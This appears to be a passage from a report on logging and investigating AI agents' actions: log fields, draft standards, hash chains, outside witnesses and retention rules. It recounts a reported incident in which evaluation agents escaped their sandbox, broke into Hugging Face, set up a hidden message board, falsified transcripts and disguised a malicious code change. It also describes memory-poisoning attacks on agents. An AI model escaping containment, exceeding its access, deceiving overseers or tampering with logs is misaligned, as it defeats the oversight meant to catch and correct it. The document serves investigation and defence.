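Ezell and colleagues wrote about incidents in general, while *Beyond Predictable Paths* focuses on attacks and draws on 23 experts from universities and industry. It adds several log fields that matter when an agent keeps notes between tasks or passes work to other agents.

An attacker may alter an agent's memory long before any harm occurs. Suppose the purchasing agent had also saved a note on Monday that the timber supplier had changed banks. The clerk could correct the database after the fraud, but the agent could then read its note and put the false number back. The paper therefore recommends logging everything the agent reads from and writes to memory. If the agent can edit a data source, a version number may not be enough, so the operator should keep the actual contents.

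It also calls for logging the full context, meaning all the text available to the model at each step. This takes much more storage than a list of actions, and the paper leaves open how to collect it efficiently.

Delegation creates another gap. If the purchasing agent asked a second agent to "keep supplier details up to date", and the second agent read the forged email, the purchasing agent's log might contain only the request and the reply "done". *Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes recording all messages between agents, the chain back to whoever started the task, and the identity used for each tool call. An agent using the clerk's login may have different permissions from one with its own account, and investigators need to know which it used.

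The paper separates what an agent could do from what it did. A list of available tools might include the bank account even on a day when the agent only read email. The record should also show how much independence the agent had by design and how much it exercised. If the clerk had in practice approved every payment, an investigator would want to know why nobody caught the payment in question.

The paper's list includes the authentication tokens that agents use to access tools. Anyone who reads the log could use a live token to get the same access, so an operator would do better to store a reference that identifies the token without allowing its use.

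Both lists of fields rest on expert judgement. Ezell and colleagues tried theirs on EchoLeak, but only with public information. *Beyond Predictable Paths* says researchers still need to work out which fields should be mandatory and how much activity before and after an incident to record.

### Draft standards

Several groups are trying to turn such lists into standard formats. The most detailed format specifically for agents, in Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* (2026), requires twelve fields in every record, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action and its outcome. Each record must also state whether the software wrote it before or after the action.

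Under the draft, systems that count as high-risk in the EU AI Act must record the decision to allow a payment before the money moves, and should then record the result separately. A log written only afterwards could show that the payment succeeded, but it could not prove that any check came first.

To protect privacy, the draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit records and replaces them with hashes, short fingerprints computed from the data. This limits what investigators could learn from the records. An investigator with a copy of the forged email could check it against its hash, but could not recover the email from the hash alone. The record of the payment would likewise contain a hash of the account number and the other arguments. Operators may keep the original text in a separate system linked to the audit trail, but the draft does not require them to. Recording the name of the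 language model is also optional.

Operators should also be wary of the draft's claims about compliance. It still gives the old start date, August 2026, for the AI Act's logging duties, and it describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on "AI system lifecycle processes", when that standard is about logging.

The standards bodies ISO and IEC have taken a broader approach in *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the consultation draft of ISO/IEC 24970, which covers AI systems of all kinds. It groups the events that should trigger a log entry into ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. These events include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and model drift (a gradual change in performance). The draft separates required from recommended information. None of its headings on triggers mentions tool calls or delegation, although a broad category such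 as users' requests might cover some of them. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

The European draft, prEN 18229-1, is the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). According to a Serbian catalogue entry (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), it contains requirements and guidance on logging for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market. Smith (2026) explains that the European standards build on the international work and relate it to the AI Act.

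| Draft | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail, by Sharif | Record format for AI agents | Second version, August 2026; one author's submission, without IETF endorsement; expires February 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging for AI systems generally | Final draft as of September 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging for AI systems on the European market | Consultation from May to July 2026; "Under Approval" in late September |

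The two formal standards could matter a great deal even though they are voluntary. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Most developers of high-risk agents would then have good reason to use the log fields it specifies. The catalogue entry for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 listed a publication date of June 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

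Engineers can also use the shared field names for AI model calls published by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for tracing activity through software. These names make logs from different products easier to compare, but an operator can use them without recording the contents of a call.

### Reasoning traces

Two agents could make the same tool calls in response to an emailed payment request, but for different reasons. One might wrongly write that the email came from the supplier's usual address. The other might notice the strange address but write that its instructions were to pay promptly. The first agent's firm would need a better check on senders, and the second agent's firm would need a better instruction. The agents' reasoning traces could be the only records that show this difference.

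Ezell and colleagues treat reasoning traces as evidence for every kind of cause they consider, including the agent's design, its circumstances and its handling of the task. They cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's trace showed that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. They also warn that a trace does not always reflect the process that produced the action.

Operators can record an agent's reasoning trace only if the developer supplies it. Ezell and colleagues note that developers may have access to reasoning that other parties never see. Some of the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued provided only summaries of their reasoning.

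A summary may leave out the important part. "Updated supplier details after receiving notice" would be accurate for both of the agents above, but the furniture maker couldn't tell from it which problem to fix. The firm could log the summary and the time it arrived, but couldn't check the summary against the original.

If the developer supplies the reasoning as encrypted text, the operator can store it but can't read it. Investigators would then need the developer's help, and the developer would need to have kept the key. Sharif's draft allows an optional field for a hash of the reasoning, but investigators couldn't recover the reasoning from the hash. They could use it to confirm that a trace disclosed later was the original, but only if someone with access to the readable text had computed the hash at the time.

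Many operators could therefore not comply with a law that required them to log full reasoning. The EU AI Act avoids this problem by covering only logs under a company's control. The furniture maker could ask for access to the traces in its contract. It could also have the agent write a short reason for each payment as part of its ordinary output. The clerk could read this, although an explanation written for the log may differ from the reasoning that came before the payment.

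## Can the log be trusted?

A log can contain every field an investigator would want and still be misleading. At the furniture maker, the vendor might want to hide a fault in its software, and the clerk a careless instruction. A fraudster with access to the mailbox might also have access to the log. Some agents can write to the files that record their own actions.

A log is trustworthy if nobody has changed or deleted an entry since the software wrote it, every relevant action has an entry, and each entry was true when written. An entry reading "sender's address checked" is false if the agent never checked the address, even if nobody has altered the entry since. Tamper-evident logging mainly protects against later alteration, and does much less to ensure that the log is complete or that its entries are true.

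### A chain of four records

Engineers usually protect a log with hashes, which are fingerprints computed from the data. The same data always produce the same hash, and changing one digit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different records that share a hash under a standard method such as SHA-256.

A hash chain links the records together. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service that decides what an agent may do and logs each decision. Every record in its log has a sequence number, the previous record's fingerprint and its own. The software calculates a record's own fingerprint like this, where H stands for SHA-256:

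fingerprint of record 3 = H(fingerprint of record 2, the number 3, contents of record 3)

The table shows a chain for the fraudulent timber payment. The fingerprints are invented, and have four characters instead of the usual 64.

| Record | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent read email with new bank details | None | a41f |
| 2 | Agent changed supplier's account number | a41f | c09b |
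| 3 | Agent read invoice for €8,400 | c09b | 5e72 |
| 4 | Agent ordered payment of €8,400 | 5e72 | 18d3 |

Suppose the vendor changes "Agent" to "Clerk" in record 2 to blame the clerk. Anyone who recalculates the fingerprint from the new contents gets 93aa, but the record lists c09b, so the check fails. The vendor could replace c09b with 93aa, but then record 3 would no longer match, because it still lists c09b as the previous fingerprint.

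Deleting record 4 is easier to hide. Records 1 to 3 are still consistent with each other, and the log now seems to end with the agent reading an invoice, with no sign of a payment.

The vendor could also change record 2 and then recalculate every fingerprint from there on, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The rebuilt chain might end in f6e0 instead of 18d3, but it would pass every check. A reader who had never seen the original ending couldn't tell that the log had been changed. Digital signatures would not help if the vendor held the signing key, because the vendor could sign the new version too. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging tool, gives the example of an operator who deletes an embarrassing day's records and re-seals the chain.

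### An outside witness

A witness is a party outside the operator's control that holds a fingerprint of the log. Brian Kuan, who wrote the tool in Help Net Security's article, suggests that the witness regularly store the number of records and the last fingerprint. On Wednesday evening the furniture maker's witness would store "4" and "18d3". If the vendor later deleted the payment record, the log would have only three records, and if it rebuilt the chain, the last fingerprint would no longer match the stored one. An auditor could detect either change by comparing the log with the witness's values. The witness would never have seen the firm's emails.

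The protection begins only when the witness receives the numbers. If a vendor sends them every evening, it can rewrite the morning's records until then. The witness also can't restore lost or altered records. It can show that the chain once ended in 18d3, but not what record 4 contained, so somebody still has to keep a copy of the log itself.

A witness must be independent to be much use to outsiders. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that people must still trust the operator if the operator runs the protected log. Kuan likewise says that a witness run by the operator proves nothing to the operator's customers. He has an interest in this argument because he plans to fund his tool by selling a witness service, but the argument holds for anyone's product.

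The witness can also be a shared ledger or a timestamping service. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) publishes fingerprints on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single firm controls. *Mandato* (2026) has a timestamping service seal them. If the EU recognised that service as "qualified", EU law would presume that the sealed fingerprints were intact unless the other side in a dispute showed otherwise.

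### Checking one record without reading the rest

To verify a record in a simple hash chain, an auditor needs every record between it and the last fingerprint the witness holds. At the furniture maker, those could include a colleague's sick note. A Merkle tree avoids the need for those other records by combining fingerprints in pairs.

For the four records above, the software would combine the fingerprints of records 1 and 2 into one fingerprint, and those of records 3 and 4 into another. It would then combine these two into a final fingerprint, called the root, and send the root to the witness. To prove that the payment was in the log, the vendor would give the auditor record 4, the fingerprint of record 3, and the combined fingerprint of records 1 and 2. The auditor could recalculate the root from these and compare it with the witness's copy, without reading any other record.

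The proof stays short even for a very large log, because each extra fingerprint in it doubles the number of records the tree can hold. A log of about a million records needs a proof of only 20 fingerprints. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach, in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of 3 kilobytes.

Merkle trees also allow a consistency proof, which shows that Friday's log still contains all of Monday's records, unchanged and in the same order. This makes it hard for a vendor to keep one version for its customer and another for a regulator, as long as the customer and regulator compare the roots they receive.

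The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Right to History* notes that it now protects billions of certificates. It works well partly because browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that come without proof of logging, so a website gains little from an unlogged one. Agents' actions have no equivalent check yet. A bank could refuse any agent's payment order that comes without proof of a log entry, but this would cover only payments through that bank, not the agent's emails or database changes.

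### Actions that never reached the log

None of these methods can show that the software recorded everything. *Agent Flight Recorder* says that it does not try to guarantee completeness. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. That could be true of requests that pass through its checkpoint, but a payment the agent made by another route would leave no record there.

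Zhao proves the general point by comparing two cases. In one, a firm's agent sends only approved emails. In the other, it also sends one unapproved email, which the firm leaves out of the log. The firm gives the auditor identical entries, signatures and fingerprints in both cases, so the auditor cannot tell from them whether an email was left out.

The solution is a record that the operator does not write. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The researchers presumably planted errors about actions that the outside log covered, so its perfect score is weak evidence about actions it did not cover. Even so, the hash chain's failure is a concern for anyone who plans to rely on one alone.

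Tool providers already keep such outside records. If the furniture maker's vendor deleted the payment from its log, the bank statement would still show €8,400 leaving the account. The vendor would need the bank's help to hide the payment. The bank's record can also expose a false entry, such as a successful payment that the agent's log lists as failed.

The bank still can't tell an auditor why the agent made the payment or what it did with other tools. Zhao points out that one genuine record of an unapproved payment, together with a complete list of approvals, is enough to prove that the agent broke a rule, but proving that it never did requires independent records of every way it could have.

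*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for groups of agents, is meant to cover those routes with recorders that the agents do not control. The recorders log model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a jump from 41 to 43 shows that an entry is missing. The design still can't detect anything that happens on a route without a recorder.

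In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four popular open-source agents that run on a user's own machine. By the standards of an operating system, three had no system logging and the fourth had only partial logging. The paper also lists session logs among the resources that the model can access directly. Adding a hash chain to such a log would not stop the agent from supplying false entries.

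### The attack on Hugging Face

An attack in July 2026 provides an unusually detailed test of agent logs. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their test environment and took over a sandbox, an isolated cloud computer that another organisation was renting. From there they broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had to work out what had happened without OpenAI's records. Its *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), published on 16 July, said that it had analysed more than 17,000 events from what it called the "full attacker action log". It did not yet know which model was behind the attack. The firm was more careful in its later timeline, whose summary Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions, in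 about 6,280 groups, between 9 and 13 July. These actions came from the agents' logs on the outside sandbox, only some of which Hugging Face could retrieve.

It matched these actions against logs from its own platform, so it had two separate records of the same events. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, but it deciphered most of the encrypted material.

This record was good enough to reconstruct the agent's route into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline, as saying that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud service as a "dry run", which simulates the request without carrying it out. A log that left out this setting would have made it look as if the agent was trying to wreck the firm's systems. Most of the 17,600 actions also failed, so a log without results would have exaggerated what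 the attack achieved.

Hugging Face's evidence was weaker on who had acted and why. In the timeline, Hugging Face refers to "the agent" and infers that it wanted to steal the solutions to its test. Investigators with access to OpenAI's records later found that about 700 agents had taken part, and that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face may not have been able to tell how many agents were sending commands, because the commands arrived through a shared sandbox. The investigators inferred the motive largely from reasoning traces, which Hugging Face did not have.

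The firm also concluded that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, which is the kind of negative claim Zhao warns about. The partial logs from the sandbox couldn't establish this, so the claim depends on whether Hugging Face's own logs covered every route to its customers' data. The later investigation did not examine the extent of the damage, so it doesn't settle the question.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each had a record that the other needed, and OpenAI did not at first understand what its own records meant. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after the disclosure on 16 July without realising that its own agents were responsible. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that OpenAI had found during a separate investigation. OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the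 same only when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

### What was missing from OpenAI's records

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It describes six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Under the terms of the work, OpenAI could redact what they published.

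The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They also had 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised inside an internal store for software packages. Almost nine in ten of these entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to send, so the number of entries is misleading. The investigators identified 5,855 files but could decode only about three-quarters, because the rest were incomplete or corrupted.

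The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each agent's run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example after checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times of the actions in between.

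They tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was around 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the known times tended to come in clusters, which made the test easier than the real task. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. An error that large could make an effect appear to come before its cause, such as an agent using a stolen password before another agent had found it.

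The investigators also had difficulty telling whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To test how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find who wrote only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

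OpenAI then supplied a larger set of transcripts, which it selected by searching for agents that used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely agent. They could not trace the remaining one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

This check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records. Without the board, the investigators might have assumed that the 285 transcripts covered most of what happened. The check could still miss an agent that took part in the attack without using the board, if its transcript was also missing.

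Most of the transcripts also had small gaps. Some ended before the agent stopped working, and one agent posted a message two hours after its transcript ended. Other gaps appeared when an agent's container, the isolated environment it runs in, reverted to an earlier state and lost its recent history. One agent noticed messages on the board that it had evidently written but could not remember sending.

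A larger loss happened before the investigators started work. By late June, agents were using an earlier message board in the same software store. After their activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated and switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, which erased all the messages on the old board. OpenAI assured the investigators that they were missing no critical steps from that period, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch and could not check this.

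The surviving records may not all have been accurate either. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators could not rule out subtler changes. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board, since they had seen agents try to delete messages but never succeed. But they couldn't be sure, because they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

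### Reading at scale

Even a perfect log is useless if it is too long for anyone to read. Help Net Security calculates that spending one minute on each of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face would take a person twelve days without a break. OpenAI's transcripts were much longer, and many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words).

Both investigations therefore used AI to read the logs. Hugging Face says AI agents let it finish in hours work that would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face did not publish an error rate, so its account is better evidence of speed than of accuracy.

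Wijk and colleagues were more open about what went wrong. They spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits on analysis, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. OpenAI's own technical report names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the two models involved, although an internal research model drove most of the intrusion.

Some of the errors were simple. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed examples that a later search found.

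Others were errors of judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. An investigator who read only the summary would have formed too favourable a view of the agent.

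The investigators found no case of the model lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They worried that reading about agents that worked together might make the model more inclined to protect them. They had no evidence that this happened, but the risk is a good reason to avoid using a model to investigate copies of itself.

The investigators checked what they could by hand, but a short message from the board made little sense without many pages of context. They also had to read the AI analysts' reports, which ran to well over a thousand pages. They ran twelve searches across the transcripts, on subjects ranging from attempts to hide activity to the few times an agent considered alerting a person, and did not have time to read much of the output from several of them.

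The human investigators also made mistakes. They at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their last visit that it was an agent's name. They still think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors. But no team could have read this much material in six days without AI, so the realistic alternative was to leave most of it unread.

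AI therefore seems to read logs well enough to find passages worth a person's attention, and to count things that people can check by sampling. Its reading is much less reliable as the only basis for a claim about an agent's intent or a claim that something never happened.

### Safeguards that would have helped

The simplest improvement would have been to include the time of every action in the transcripts. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions when the investigators wanted to test their estimates, so at least some of this information existed outside the transcripts.

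Some agents edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI had recorded by a different mechanism outside the agents' reach. Sending each action to separate storage as it happened could also have closed many of the gaps, because the record would probably have survived when a container lost its recent history. Numbered entries, as in *HANSARD*, would have shown exactly where anything was still missing.

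A hash chain with an outside witness would have added less, because the known gaps did not come from anyone altering a finished transcript. A witness could have made the investigators more confident that nobody had altered one, but it would not have detected entries that were false when they were written. To detect those, OpenAI would have needed a second record of what its computers actually did, kept where the agents could not reach it.

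The message board is a harder case because nobody had set it up as a means of communication, so recorders on the approved channels between agents would have missed it. OpenAI could have caught the messages only by also logging the software store or copying it regularly. A copy made before the switch would have saved the board that vanished on 6 July, but a witness would not have, because a fingerprint can't bring back the text.

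OpenAI and Hugging Face might have saved several days by exchanging evidence faster. Identifiers on OpenAI's own traffic would probably not have been enough to connect the two incidents, because the agents reached Hugging Face through someone else's sandbox. The stolen credentials eventually connected them, but OpenAI did not begin the investigation that found those credentials until 19 July. Hugging Face had identified and cancelled the affected credentials by 16 July, the day OpenAI contacted it. If Hugging Face had sent a list of them that day, OpenAI could have searched its own records for them.

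Investigators who use AI to analyze the log could choose a model that had no part in the incident and have people read a random sample of the original records. They could also plant a few known examples in the material the AI reads to measure how many it finds. These steps would make errors easier to estimate but would not remove them.

The furniture maker needs much less than OpenAI. It could have the vendor send a daily fingerprint of the log to its accountant, and compare the log with its bank statement every week. The comparison would reveal a payment missing from the log, but not the fraud, because both records would show €8,400 going to the same wrong account. To find the fraud, the firm would have to compare them with the timber supplier's record of what it had received.

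## How long should logs be kept?

The furniture maker can compare its log with the timber supplier's records only if it still has the log. In the invented case, the supplier called three weeks after the payment, so a firm that deleted its logs after a month would still have had the evidence. A slower supplier might have taken six months to call, and by then that firm's log would have been gone.

Keeping logs for another month preserves evidence of harms that nobody has noticed yet. It also enlarges the archive that a thief could steal or a court could demand, and prolongs the intrusion on people who appear in the logs by accident, such as a colleague who emailed in sick.

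### A worked example

The figures in this example are assumed, to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the purchasing agent completes 40 runs on each of 250 working days, or 10,000 a year, and each run logs one megabyte of text. Suppose also that for 80% of harmful runs, somebody soon complains and discovery takes one month on average. For the other 20%, nobody has an obvious reason to complain, and discovery takes twelve months on average.

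If an undiscovered case of either kind is equally likely to come to light at any moment, the share of cases whose evidence has gone by the time of discovery is:

share lost = 0.8 × e^(−T) + 0.2 × e^(−T/12)

T is the retention period in months, and e is about 2.718. Plain cloud storage costs roughly €0.02 per gigabyte per month in this example.

| Retention | All cases lost | Quick cases lost | Slow cases lost | Runs a thief could take | Storage per month |
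|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 48% | 37% | 92% | About 830 | €0.02 |
| 6 months | 12% | Under 1% | 61% | 5,000 | €0.10 |
| 24 months | 3% | Almost none | 14% | 20,000 | €0.40 |

Keeping logs for six months instead of one preserves the evidence in about 36 more cases out of every 100, or about seven for each added month. After that, each further month preserves it in only about half a case more, while the number of exposed runs keeps growing at the same rate. This is a reason to stop at six months, but a weaker one than it seems, because almost all the cases lost at that point are slow ones, and harm that goes unnoticed for a year has often been growing the whole time.

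The result also depends heavily on the guessed share of slow cases. If they made up 40% of the total, a six-month log would lose 24% of cases instead of 12%. A firm can't easily correct the guess from experience, because it learns the delay only in cases it manages to discover and date. If it deletes its logs after a month, it will rarely be able to date a slow case, and its records will make discovery look faster than it is.

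Storage costs hardly matter at this scale. The two-year archive costs less than €5 a year. Some software saves the model's whole context at every step, which might make the log twenty times larger, but the firm would still pay only about €8 a month. Screenshots and video would cost more.

Reading logs costs far more than storing them. One run's log is about a megabyte, or roughly 170,000 words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute more than eleven hours. At €40 an hour, that comes to about €450, enough to store the whole archive for more than ninety years. A language model priced at €2 per million tokens could read the same log for about €0.50, but reading all 20,000 runs would still cost €10,000, and somebody would have to check what it found.

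Srikumar and Nguyen warned that a bank would find it impractical to retain and process everything its agents did. On the assumptions above, a bank with a million runs a day could store a year of text for about €7,300 a month, so processing is probably the larger obstacle. Srikumar and Nguyen cite cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. Longer retention doesn't by itself create this work, since most stored runs can stay unread until someone has a reason to open them.

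### Slow compromises and the six-month minimum

The EU AI Act's six-month minimum would cover nearly all the quick cases in the example, but far fewer of those in which an attacker prepares an agent gradually. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that the six months may pass before anyone recognises such a compromise.

Suppose that in January a stranger's email leads the purchasing agent to save a note that the timber supplier "confirms account changes by email". In March another email adds a false contact name to the note. In September forged bank details arrive. The agent checks them against its note, finds that everything matches, and pays. The supplier complains in October.

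A six-month log now goes back only to April. Investigators can read the September email and see that the agent relied on its note, but the log no longer contains the emails that planted the note. The investigators may conclude that the agent misjudged one message and leave the note in place.

In cases like this, the firm should count the delay from the earliest record an investigator would need. In October the evidence was nine months old, although the harm had occurred only a month earlier.

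Nobody has published a good estimate of how common these attacks are. *Beyond Predictable Paths* itself cites research finding that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. But unintentional faults can also take a long time to detect. It might take a year of decisions to show clearly that a recruitment agent slightly marks down older applicants, and a six-month log would never hold more than half of those decisions.

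### The duty to delete

By contrast, Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its stated purposes require. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the organisation has to choose one and be able to justify it. A possible future need is a weak justification for keeping an entire mailbox.

The AI Act requires a high-risk agent's logs to be kept for at least six months. An operator that keeps them longer needs its own reason. The furniture maker needs one from the start, because its agent falls outside the Act's logging duties. Preventing fraud and defending against claims are both good reasons, but they justify keeping the record of a changed account number for much longer than the text of a sick note the agent happened to read.

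People can also ask an organisation to erase data about them, but the GDPR lets it refuse if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

Deleting a record's contents can interfere with tamper-evident logging, because in the simple hash chain nobody can then recalculate the record's fingerprint. Engineers can avoid this by first hashing the contents together with a random number and putting only the result in the chain. The firm can later delete the contents and the random number, and an auditor can still confirm that the chain is unbroken. Without the random number, someone could guess a short entry, such as an account number, and test the guess against the fingerprint.

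### What developers keep

An operator that relies on its developer's copy of the log can usually consult it for about a month. OpenAI's *Your data*, the retention terms for its programming interface (API), says that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *API and data retention* is less clear about ordinary models, because it calls 30 days the "standard" setting but also says that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default. An operator would be wise to have its contract specify what is kept and for how long.

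Both companies offer zero data retention to customers they approve. But hosted agents often aren't covered, because the service has to store what an agent was doing from one step to the next.

| Service | How long the developer keeps the content | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary model calls | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring; some features also store responses for 30 days | With approval, for most |
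| OpenAI, hosted agents | 30 days for abuse monitoring; saved state until the customer deletes it | Not available |
| Anthropic, hosted "Managed Agents" | Transcripts until the customer deletes them | Only if the customer hosts the agents |
| Anthropic, most capable models | At least 30 days | Only if Anthropic expressly authorises it |
| Anthropic, content flagged by safety systems | Up to two years | Makes no difference |

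Anthropic's retention periods vary widely even for similar work. By default, it keeps transcripts of sessions run on employees' own machines, in products such as Claude Code, for six years if they are available through its compliance service for businesses. Anthropic could therefore keep a furniture maker's transcripts for six years, for a month or not at all, depending on which product the clerk used.

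The exception for the most capable models dates from June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, which by November included Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The exception exists because some misuse shows only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that discards each request after checking it would treat the failed attempts as unrelated.

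Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an Anthropic risk report predicting that the company's data retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success". Anthropic has since softened the rule. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention.

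In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention and previewed automated checks that look for patterns across stored requests. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Under its terms, OpenAI can still withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers. It may also keep flagged content and have people review it if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

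Under these arrangements, the operator decides how long to keep the logs and takes on some of the work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a customer who receives the alerts also needs staff to review them.

Keeping logs for thirty days may be enough for a developer looking for an ongoing campaign of attacks. It is poorly suited to explaining an operator's loss because, under the worked example's assumptions, nearly half of such losses would be discovered after the logs were deleted.

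### The ChatGPT logs

A stated retention period is also only a default, as a copyright case against OpenAI shows. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how the product used and reproduced their articles.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued a preservation order requiring OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. Katten's *Every Prompt Leaves A Record* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, notes that the order included logs users had asked OpenAI to delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days unless the law required it to keep them. Under the order, if someone deleted a chat about their divorce that June, OpenAI had to keep it, even though that person had no part in the lawsuit.

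OpenAI objected that it would have to keep billions of conversations, but the court upheld the order. The order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention.

OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides agreed to drop it, and the company resumed its usual deletions. It still had to keep most of what it had saved while the duty applied.

By then the parties were also disputing which logs OpenAI should hand over. The news organisations had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. In *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, Lee (2026) suggests that the company probably expected to control what the sample would reveal. It wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations.

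Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), she found that the company had not explained how users' privacy was at risk given the court's protective order, which restricts how the other side may use the material. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

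OpenAI had the 20 million logs because of its ordinary retention, not because of the preservation order. It drew the sample from chats between December 2022 and November 2024, months before the order. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) says that the company keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business. Most of the users whose chats were exposed had presumably never pressed delete.

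Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organisations then asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and concealing tools that could search for their content. In August 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reported that OpenAI denied breaching a preservation order. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright claims, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

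Agent logs could easily end up in the same position. A developer might have to keep its copy of the furniture maker's invoices for months because of somebody else's lawsuit. The furniture maker would have a similar duty to keep its own copy as soon as it could reasonably expect a dispute, which would probably be when the supplier called. Katten advises businesses to consider at that point whether they must suspend automatic deletion of relevant AI records, and warns of sanctions if they lose records they had a duty to keep.

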